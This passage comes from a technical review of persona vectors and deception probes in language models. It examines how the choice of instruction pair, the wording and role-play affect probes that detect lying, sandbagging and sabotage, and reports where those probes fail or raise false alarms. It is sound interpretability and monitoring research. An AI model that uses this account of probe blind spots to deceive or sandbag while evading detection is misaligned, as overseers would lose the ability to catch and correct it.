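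$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference of means, and the two terms in the denominator are the total variances of the activations on the positive and negative sides. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers. The agreement between individual pairs and the average vector, which Braun had already linked to steering success in one model, correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

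A researcher can therefore compute the ratio before steering to check whether a vector is likely to fail. Bhattarai and Alhanai also suggest that the ratio predicts steering because it shows how closely the vector matches the model's true direction for the behaviour.

Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so the researchers used artificial activations to test how well the difference of means recovers a known one. Each activation was the sum of one target direction and several noise directions. The target's strength was drawn from different distributions for positive and negative examples, while the noise was random. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the target direction.

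The artificial data leave out the main problem with trait prompts, which is that an unwanted difference such as length can recur in every pair instead of averaging out as random noise tends to. In the first section's toy example, making the cruel answers shorter changed the difference of means from (4, 0) to (4, −3). If the total variance within the two groups is 10 in both cases, this confound raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.6 to 2.5 but lowers the cosine with the cruelty direction from 1 to 0.8. A high ratio indicates that the extraction found a consistent difference, but that difference may not be the trait. The ratio's relationship with steerability is also only a correlation, and the test questions came from the same datasets as the vectors, so they could share the same confounds.

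Research on individual steering failures has a similar problem. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) groups the prompts on which steering failed into four types. In the most common type, which accounted for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation had a negative projection on the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, which assumes that the vector represents the concept correctly. If the vector also contains something else, such as a topic or an answer format, the model could encode the concept and the activation could still have a negative projection.

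A vector that steers well on average can contain parts that work against the intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* identified the directions in which a small change to a CAA vector affected behaviour most, then steered with only the part of the vector that lay along those directions. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, this part reversed the intended effect, moving the model the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. It might act differently when the rest of the vector is present, because the model's response is not linear. Even so, the whole vector's average success does not mean that each part of it promotes the trait.

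## How prompt choice changes what a detector catches

Trait directions can also serve as detectors, and the effect of prompts on detection is best documented for deception. Researchers often train a deception probe on an instruction pair, with one system prompt that tells the model to be honest and another that tells it to deceive. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes and found that the choice of pair accounted for most of the differences in how well they worked.

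### Training a probe on an instruction pair

The default pair follows earlier work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". Training has four steps:

1. The researchers put the honest prompt before a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They supply the statement as the model's reply, so the model generates nothing.
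2. They put the same statement after the deceptive prompt.
3. They record the residual-stream activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five, and average them.
4. They fit a classifier that tells from the averaged activation which prompt came first.

The classifier is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{deceptive prompt} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

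Here $h$ is the activation, and the fitting procedure chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The vector $w$ is a direction, like a difference of means, but the procedure chooses it to separate the two groups as well as possible. To score a new reply, the researchers average its activations and compute $w \cdot h + b$. Replies with higher scores count as more deceptive.

Without the last five tokens, the probe is trained on activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for "largest" or "smallest". It therefore cannot learn to recognise false statements, and has to use whatever the prompt changed in the model's state.

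Natarajan and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off. AUC equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means the probe scores every deceptive reply above every honest one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

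### Performance with 57 pairs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two groups of prompts. The first has 23 pairs that follow a published taxonomy of deception. Sixteen target a type of deception, and seven are controls for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, role-play or not knowing the answer. The second has 34 different framings of a general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

| Pair | From the honest prompt | From the deceptive prompt |
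|---|---|---|
| White lie | "Answer plainly and truthfully" | "tell a pleasant white lie to spare feelings" |
| Concealment | "Be transparent about the basis for your claims" | "omit relevant context" |
| Pressure | "State the truth even when it's inconvenient" | "Give the more favorable or convenient answer" |
| Framing as an instruction | "Always tell the truth" | "Always tell lies" |
| Framing as an identity | "You are a helpful and forthright AI" | "You are a helpful and misleading AI" |

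The researchers trained the 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair, the layer, the set of training facts and the tokens they averaged over. They scored each probe on replies held out from three deception datasets. In an analysis of variance, the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained.

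For the main comparison, they fixed the other factors and tested the probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma had written itself. With the default pair, the mean AUC was 0.689. The best single pair that did not use the taxonomy reached 0.721, and choosing the best taxonomy pair separately for each dataset gave 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

| Dataset | Default pair | Best taxonomy pair |
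|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (persuading a user of a claim) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie and separately checks what they believe. On its known-facts questions, the default probe did worse than chance, and the prompt pair about pressure gave the best result. Part of the gain over the default probe comes from correcting the direction of the ranking, since simply reversing the default probe's scores would have given an AUC of 0.626. However, a developer would need labelled examples to know to reverse them.

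The activations contained the information that the default probe missed. Probes trained on labelled examples from each test dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes may have exploited dataset quirks, so their scores are an upper limit on what a better instruction pair could achieve.

### Wording or meaning

The 70.6% does not show how much a paraphrase would change a probe. Changing the pair from "white lie" to "concealment" changes both the words and the behaviour they describe. To separate the two, researchers would need several wordings $w$ for each meaning $t$. With equal numbers of wordings, the variation between pairs then splits exactly:

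$$\sum_{t,w} (\bar a_{tw} - \bar a)^2 = \sum_{t,w} (\bar a_t - \bar a)^2 + \sum_{t,w} (\bar a_{tw} - \bar a_t)^2$$

Here $\bar a_{tw}$ is the mean AUC for one pair, $\bar a_t$ is the mean over all wordings of one meaning, and $\bar a$ is the overall mean. The first sum on the right measures the effect of meaning, and the second measures the effect of wording. Each deception type in the taxonomy has only one pair, so its wording and meaning always change together.

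The framing variations come closer to a test of wording, but Natarajan and colleagues don't report how much of the variance these variations explain alone. The nearest figure is the 0.032 gain from the default pair to the best single pair, about 30% of the total gain of 0.108. This shows how much a good general prompt can add, but not the spread among the 34, since the worst of them could be far below the default. The 34 also differ somewhat in meaning. "Provide inaccurate information" could describe an honest mistake, while another prompt tells the model that its purpose is to confuse users.

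The size of the 70.6% also depends on which pairs went into the analysis, because a more varied set of prompts produces more variation between prompts. Natarajan and colleagues do not specify the pairs, or whether they included the seven controls. A probe that learned to recognise jokes would probably detect lies badly, and including several such probes would raise the prompt's share. Suppose that the controls supplied half of the variation between pairs. Without them, and with the other variation unchanged, the share would fall to

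$$\frac{35.3}{35.3 + 29.4} \approx 55\%$$

The pair would still matter far more than the other factors. But those factors also had a limited range. The comparison included only three layers, and the share for layers might have been larger if the researchers had included very early ones.

Other studies suggest that wording alone has a moderate effect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trained probes on a model's answer to a follow-up question about its previous reply. It compared "Did you lie in the last message", "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?", changing only the question. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, for which chance is 0.5. The medians over 30 models were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. The gap was sometimes much larger for individual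 models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the three questions gave 0.87, 0.73 and 0.78.

Changing the prompt may have less effect in larger models. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also takes its probe readings after a follow-up question. In a test of detecting sabotage by AI agents, changing the question moved the AUC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more. The questions differed in specificity as well as wording, so paraphrasing alone should have a smaller effect.

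*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to separate true statements from false ones, under several explicit instructions and with no instruction, and compares the resulting directions. Directions from differently worded instructions had high cosine similarity with one another, but mostly low similarity with the direction found without an instruction. For these probes, having an instruction mattered more than how it was phrased. An instruction-pair probe could be more sensitive to wording, because it learns from the difference between two instructions rather than from the truth of the statements.

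### Does the probe detect intent?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. Their main argument is that changing the training facts hardly affected performance. If the probe had learned something about the subject of the statements, such as whales or history, changing the subject should have changed its performance.

The design makes this result likely whatever the probe detects. The same statements follow both prompts, so the classifier cannot use their content to tell the prompts apart. One training set contained no facts, and the researchers took activations from the chat format's control tokens instead. A probe that detected obedience to an odd instruction, or making things up, would be just as insensitive to the choice of facts.

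The training labels also record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which these two labels agree when the instructions are equally common:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If it never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the instruction label matches whether the model lied in 80% of examples. In Natarajan and colleagues' training data, the same supplied statements appear under both prompts, so the two rates are equal and the labels match in 50% of examples. A probe trained this way detects lying only if an instruction to deceive puts the model in a state that also occurs when it lies for other reasons. AUCs well above 0.5 on most of the test datasets suggest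 that this is often true. But when *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests such probes on a model's own replies in a game, they do not consistently score lies above honest replies.

The scores from different probes give some support to the intent reading. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores that each pair of probes gave to the same replies, and the seven control probes clustered separately from the deception probes. If the deception probes detected only role-play, their scores should have resembled those of the role-play control.

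The same analysis counts against the idea that each probe detects the type of deception in its prompt. Scores from the probes for white lies, forgery, false alarms, exaggeration, evasion and misleading tricks correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, even though their prompts describe intentions as different as sparing someone's feelings and fabricating evidence. Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that many prompts lead to a smaller number of underlying directions for deceptive intent. The correlations would also fit a single broad direction for departing from the plain truth, whatever the motive.

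### False alarms on role-play and fiction

The default probe flagged many harmless replies that contained fiction. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may respond whenever the model makes up something untrue, whatever the purpose. These false alarms would make the probe of little use to a company that wants to know when its chatbot deceives customers.

The default probe also made the opposite mistake, flagging a truthful answer as deceptive. This happened in a scenario about Boeing, where the model's role put loyalty to the company in conflict with telling the truth. A probe trained on the pair for overt lies, which contrasts stating the truth with stating the opposite, classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

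von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of failure directly. They had models answer factual questions as the ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the characters' were false. Because the two kinds of answer came with different system prompts, a probe could separate them by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answer differed.

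In another test, the system prompt requires a number in square brackets and the question is 7 + 6. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for four probes trained on different data. An AUC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks format rule |
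|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True or false answer after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statement, including cases where the prompt demands the false one | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe in the first row looked useful when the two answers followed different prompts, but it scored slightly below chance when they followed the same prompt. In the format test, it gave the wrong answer the higher honesty score in 83% of comparisons. Whether an answer complied with the instruction evidently affected the probe's score more than whether the answer was true.

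A likely explanation lies in the training data. In von Klinski and colleagues' version of this probe, all the statements are true. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest, so the "dishonest" examples are also examples of disobedience. The missing final tokens should weaken this confound, but the model may often guess how a familiar fact will end. The Boeing error fits this explanation, because a spokesperson who tells the truth disobeys the role. Natarajan and colleagues trained on both true and false statements, which should make disobedience a less consistent cue, so the explanation may apply less to their probes.

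The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Some of its training prompts order the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the data include both the true and the false answer. Truth and obedience therefore conflict in part of the training set, where the probe cannot rely on obedience. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove this confound. Its 0.976 with the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained none of them. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter when both answers followed the wizard's prompt.

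Whether a detector should flag the wizard depends on its purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, because a user may be misled even when the model is playing a part. Natarajan and colleagues want probes that do not flag harmless role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that one could argue fictional text is not false. Flagging the wizard would be correct under von Klinski and colleagues' definition but an error under Natarajan and colleagues', so AUCs from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

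### How much of the gain is hindsight

The 0.797 average depends on choosing the best taxonomy pair for each dataset after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues disclose that they ran all the probes and reported the best performer. The best single pair did not have this advantage, because they chose it once, using 50 held-out replies from each of three datasets, and then applied it to all ten. A fair comparison would either choose one taxonomy pair for all ten datasets or choose the best framing variation separately for each.

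Choosing the highest AUC also overstates performance, because some of the lead may be luck. The MASK known-facts set has 84 honest and 125 deceptive replies, and at that size an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.035. If sixteen probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.06 above their average. Many of the probes give similar scores, so the actual overstatement is probably smaller. Luck cannot explain the rise from 0.374 to 0.697, but it could account for part of the average gap of 0.076 between the best single pair and the best pair for each dataset.

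Even a real gain may not come from matching the prompt to the type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that other aspects of the generated prompts could be responsible, and they propose checking this with synthetic datasets that each target one type. If matching matters, the concealment probe should outperform the other probes on concealment, the white-lie probe should do so on white lies, and so on. With sixteen probes and sixteen datasets, random rankings would put the matching probe first on about one dataset. The high correlations between probes suggest that many types would be hard to tell apart. The test should also use prompts and examples from different writers, because a probe might otherwise succeed by picking up phrasing that the two share.

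### A general contrast or a matched one

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers specify the deception they are worried about and train a probe for it. Developers need labelled examples of that deception to choose between candidate prompt pairs, and a separate set to test the chosen pair. Without such examples, they have to guess which pair matches, and the sixteen types don't make the choice obvious. The best pair for sandbagging, for instance, was about concealment, but "pretense" or "overt lie" would also have been reasonable guesses.

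Training one general probe on pooled, varied pairs does not clearly solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues compared the standard instruction-pair probe with a version trained on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. They tested both on trivia questions, with 64 prompts that gave the model different reasons to lie. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the standard data and 0.81 with the varied data. The varied data made the probe worse on 19 models and better on 10. On Gemma-2-9B, the model Natarajan and colleagues had used, balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

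The case for a general detector is stronger when the training data contain actual falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 varied families of examples, labelled by whether the model's statement contradicted something it had reason to believe. The probes worked well on sabotage by agents, even though this was unlike most of the training data, and they improved with more examples. This approach requires far more data than an instruction pair. Some of the probes were also small neural networks that took input from many tokens and layers, so the result does not show that one general direction would work as well.

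EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection competition, argues for using several narrow probes. Each of the five linear probes the team examined ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The probe in the team's final entry compared cases where a model told to lie did so with cases where it stayed honest under the same instruction, which avoids the problem of labelling by instruction. The team still used this probe only on conversations with tool use in which another detector had found no factual claim to check.

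Running many narrow probes has a cost in false alarms. If each of sixteen probes wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

of them. Correlated errors would lower this figure, but they would also mean that the extra probes add less.

AUC hides this kind of problem because it averages over all cut-offs, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. With a cut-off that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive episodes, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Results also depend on how researchers set the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in the published code for the original instruction-pair probe, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset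 from 96% to 73.2%.

A developer with a specific concern should therefore write several wordings of a matched pair, use labelled examples to choose the best one, and compare it with the default pair at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. The honest examples should include fiction, harmless role-play and truthful answers from characters who have a reason to lie, because the default probe failed on these. A general contrast is reasonable for a first screening when the developer has no labelled examples, but some kinds of deception may then score lower than honesty. Matching will not always produce a usable detector. For sandbagging, it raised the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657, so even the best taxonomy probe would rank an honest reply as more deceptive than a sandbagged one about a third of the time.

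## Testing a direction against the model's own behaviour

A direction can steer a model and detect a trait in text, yet reveal little about how the model behaves when nobody mentions the trait. A model can have a trait such as cruelty in three senses. It can have a concept of cruelty, which lets it write or recognise a cruel character. It can act cruelly when a prompt tells it to. Or it can be cruel by default, without being told to. A model that writes a convincing torturer may still answer ordinary questions patiently.

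Contrastive prompts directly capture what a model knows about a trait and how it acts when told to show it, because the extraction examples are either text about a character with the trait or answers from a model given that instruction. They provide only indirect evidence of the model's default behaviour, because the difference of means leaves out $m^0$, the average activation without a trait instruction.

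### Directions older than the assistant

The strongest evidence that trait directions belong to the model comes from vectors extracted before it was trained to chat. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the third-person sketches of Alex to extract vectors from 17 checkpoints, which are copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. They found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. They then added the vectors to the finished chat model as it answered neutral questions in its normal chat format. Even early vectors made its replies show the trait more strongly, and later ones generally had larger effects.

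The base model had no system prompt or assistant persona, so two of the confounds that affect ordinary persona vectors, following a system prompt and departing from the usual Assistant, cannot explain the transfer. The vectors could still encode the sketches' vocabulary and the kind of evil the sketches describe.

The transfer doesn't show that the model kept one direction throughout, because dissimilar vectors can have similar steering effects. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the final direction. In Apertus-8B, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the chat model, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly worked.

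Even if the vectors transferred perfectly, we would learn more about characters in general than about the assistant. The vectors describe Alex, and when the researchers extracted them there was no assistant whose disposition they could reflect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the same vectors to three successive versions of the chat model. The first had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second also from comparisons of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and the third also from tasks with checkable answers. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors dropped at the second stage. The vectors were identical throughout, so the researchers could not have learned from them alone that the model had become harder to push towards the trait.

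Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits a persona from representations that pretraining has already formed. Lu and colleagues took their Assistant direction from chat models and added it to the corresponding base models, which then completed sentences such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the completions more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious purpose. This fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion, since even the Assistant direction seems to draw on representations of people formed in pretraining.

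In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied similar vectors for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters experience one of 171 emotions, then extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. Such representations also influence the Assistant's behaviour. Anthropic, which developed the model, compares this to an actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The comparison suggests why these vectors are weak evidence of what the model is like by default, since an actor can draw on an understanding of grief without being a sorrowful person.

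### The same trait in another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that a model's assertiveness vector differs between personas, which suggests that the model doesn't use one general representation of assertiveness for every character. The differences were consistent across traits and personas. According to the paper, steering vectors and probes from the default assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

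This is compatible with the transfer from Alex, since vectors from different personas may share a component that is enough to steer the assistant and also have a component specific to each persona. However, changing the persona also changes the prompt. To separate the effect of the persona from that of the wording, researchers could extract assertiveness vectors from a pirate and a librarian, using several wordings for each. If cosine similarities are clearly lower between vectors from different personas than between vectors from different wordings of the same persona, the persona matters beyond its wording.

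The finding also matters for the assistant's default behaviour. A prompt that tells the model to be evil gives it a character to play, and the model might represent the trait differently if the assistant itself became harmful without such a prompt.

### A direction learned from choices

A more direct approach is to leave out the trait instructions and learn a direction from what the model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for preferences between tasks:

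1. They assembled 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests.
2. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete, randomising the order.
3. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer.
4. They recorded the residual-stream activation at the end of each task's prompt and fitted a linear probe to predict the utility.

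The probe's weights form a direction called the preference vector. Finding it required no written trait description or pair of opposed instructions, and the default Assistant received only the task text. On held-out tasks, predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the test tasks came from a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what a task is about, did worse, so the preference vector reflects more than the topic.

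The vector also affects the model's choices. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At the largest strength they report, 6% of the typical activation length, the model chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

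They then gave the model other personas. Under the default Assistant, the preference probe scored harmful exchanges 4.52 points lower than matched benign ones, but under an evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. For the text-embedding probe, trained to predict the same utilities, the difference between harmful and benign scores went only from −3.23 to −1.01. That shift of 2.22 points is about 40% of the preference probe's 5.67, so the text of the conversation could explain some of the change but probably not the reversal.

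The Assistant's probe also weakly predicted the evil persona's choices. Using activations from the evil persona, it reached a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's utilities. The two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15, so a probe that merely repeated the Assistant's preferences would have had a slightly negative correlation. This is clear evidence of some transfer, but the probe explains only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The workshop abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the full paper makes the more defensible claim that some preference information transfers.

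One objection is that the vector tracks whether a task fits the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona, but a vector representing "this task fits my instructions" could have the same effect when added to a task that does not fit. The objection is weaker for the default Assistant, which had no persona prompt.

The preference vector is therefore more likely to reflect the model's default than a direction found by giving the model opposite instructions, but it still reflects whichever persona is active. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences shared by all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were behind them, and found no clear sign of one.

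Researchers could adapt the method to character traits by scoring ordinary answers for a trait such as sycophancy and fitting a probe to predict the scores. The probe needs scores that vary, so this would probably work for sycophancy in a model that flatters some users and not others, but not for evil in a model that scores 1 or 2 out of 100 on nearly every question. The result would also depend on the choice of questions and the judge's rubric.

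### Words and choices in games

Games let researchers compare what a model says with what it does. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the persona-vector pipeline to extract an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B, with 50 moral dilemmas, five prompts for altruism and five against it. They then had the model play six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the vector added at a coefficient of 3, so the vector changed the model's choices as well as its language.

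The judge's ratings and the model's choices did not always change together. In a game where the model decides how much to compensate someone it has harmed, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the judged altruism but increased the payment by only half. In games about trusting someone after a betrayal, steering with a forgiveness vector raised the judge's forgiveness ratings but made the choices less forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

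The trait descriptions may be partly responsible. Both begin with "Responses that emphasize", followed by benefiting others in one and giving second chances in the other. This wording describes what an answer talks about, and the judge scores answers for the same trait, so the pipeline could easily favour answers that talk about generosity over those that make generous decisions. Rewriting the description in terms of what the model gives up, and filtering examples by the amount given, would test this.

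Sun and Zhang also measured projections without a trait prompt. These were similar to the projections with prompts that encouraged self-interest, and judged altruism was low in both cases. In terms of the earlier decomposition, $m^0 - m^-$ was small along this direction, so the vector mostly described the shift from the default to prompted altruism. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that the vector may represent altruism without representing its opposite, in which case a low projection would not indicate selfishness. The $15 gift fits the first explanation. Negative steering supports the second, because lowering the coefficient below −2 increased the amounts the model offered in two of the games.

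Sun and Zhang also built a vector for whether the model predicts that other players will be altruistic. When the model predicted how much another player would give, this vector changed its predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, and more consistently in the intended direction. They infer that the model represents its own behaviour and others' behaviour at least partly separately.

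This seems to conflict with the idea of one general representation for all characters, but format could explain part of the result. Like the test questions, the scenarios used to find the expectation vector were about other players. In Apertus, evil vectors also worked best in the format that had produced them. A fairer test would use the same scenarios for both vectors and change only who makes the decision.

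### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applies persona vectors to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and includes answers without steering or trait prompts. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The audit then divided the traits into three classes:

- A trait is natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points.
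- It is steerable if its unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10.
- It is intractable if its unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds little, or if the extraction gives no usable vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with "evil" missing |
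| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits are mostly those that developers try to instil. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable, including empathy and trustworthiness. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits, such as premature reassurance, was classed as natural.

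The "natural" label depends very little on the vectors. A trait with an unsteered score of 95 cannot gain more than 5 points, so it will count as natural whatever vector the researchers add. A trait at 75 would also get the label if its vector did nothing. The audit has no random-vector controls. It also did not systematically subtract the vectors, though doing so might have revealed an effect on natural traits, as it did for Feng and colleagues' "dependable" vector.

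The audit has a shortcut that uses only the unsteered score, from 20 to 40 questions, and whether the model refuses to give positive examples. It gives the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The labels therefore depend so heavily on the model's default behaviour that someone who wants to know that default can learn most of what they convey by reading and scoring uninstructed answers.

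Those scores have their own weaknesses. gpt-oss-20b judged both models, including itself. In the questions about agents, the model describes how it would proceed in a given situation, so the nine natural traits there come from stated plans. Liu and colleagues' comparison of questionnaires with choices showed that such statements can be misleading. Moving the cut-off for steering gains from 10 to 5 or 15 also changes the labels of up to ten traits per model.

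### When the model won't supply examples

The "evil" entry is missing for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce positive examples when the system prompt contained that word. Without positive examples, $m^+$ is undefined, so the difference of means cannot be calculated.

A missing direction shows that the model would not act out the trait under these prompts, and the refusal is some evidence that the model resists the trait by default. But the missing direction is only weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the trait, because a model may need to represent harm quite well to recognise and refuse a harmful request.

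*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* supports this interpretation. The researchers estimated an evil direction from a related model that did not refuse, and found that it could raise the original model's evil score. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 points, and in some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harm, then changed course. As the paper acknowledges, the original model's response to this direction doesn't establish that the direction is its only representation of harmfulness.

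When a model refuses only some of the prompts, the problem is harder to notice because the pipeline still produces a vector, possibly from only the mildest examples. Researchers should report how many examples passed the filter on each side of the contrast. They should also treat a refused trait as unmeasured, because recording it as absent would make the models trained most heavily to refuse appear to represent harm the least.

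### Does the zero point depend on the prompts?

To say how agreeable a model is by default, a researcher has to place $m^0$ on a scale. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). They record activations under a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt, and have a judge score the positive and negative answers from 0 to 100. Then

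$$c = \frac{(m^0 - m^-)\cdot(m^+ - m^-)}{\|m^+ - m^-\|^2}, \qquad \hat{s} = s^- + c\,(s^+ - s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the mean judged scores, and $c$ is how far the neutral activation lies from negative to positive, as a fraction limited to between 0 and 1. For extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, $s^-$ was 15.0, $s^+$ was 75.5 and the final score was 42.9, which implies that $c$ was about 0.46.

Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of questions, and separately with ten rewordings of the positive and negative instructions. PVNI scores varied less than scores from two standard questionnaires and less than a judge's direct scores for open-ended answers.

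This stability comes partly from the formula, which keeps the final score between the two judged scores and so leaves it little room to vary when they are close together. The table compares the gap between the judged scores, taken from a run with English prompts, with how much PVNI scores vary across the ten question sets in the same model.

| Trait | Negative prompt | Positive prompt | Gap | Standard deviation of PVNI score |
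|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 18.0 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 25.0 | 0.73 |
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 50.5 | 0.83 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 60.5 | 2.49 |

The standard deviation increases with the gap. The model scored 80.5 for agreeableness even when told to be disagreeable, so PVNI could not have given a low score whatever the neutral activation was.

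The zero point of $c$ is the negative prompt, and using the judged scores corrects for this only if they change in proportion to the activations. Suppose the activations lie on a line, with the negative prompt at 0, the neutral prompt at 4 and the positive prompt at 10, and the judged scores are 20 for the negative prompt and 80 for the positive one. The model's default then gets a score of 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. A harsher negative prompt moves its activation to −10, but its judged score can fall only to 0. The neutral activation is now 14/20 of the way along, so the default gets 0.7 × 80 = 56, which is 12 points higher even though the model's default has not changed.

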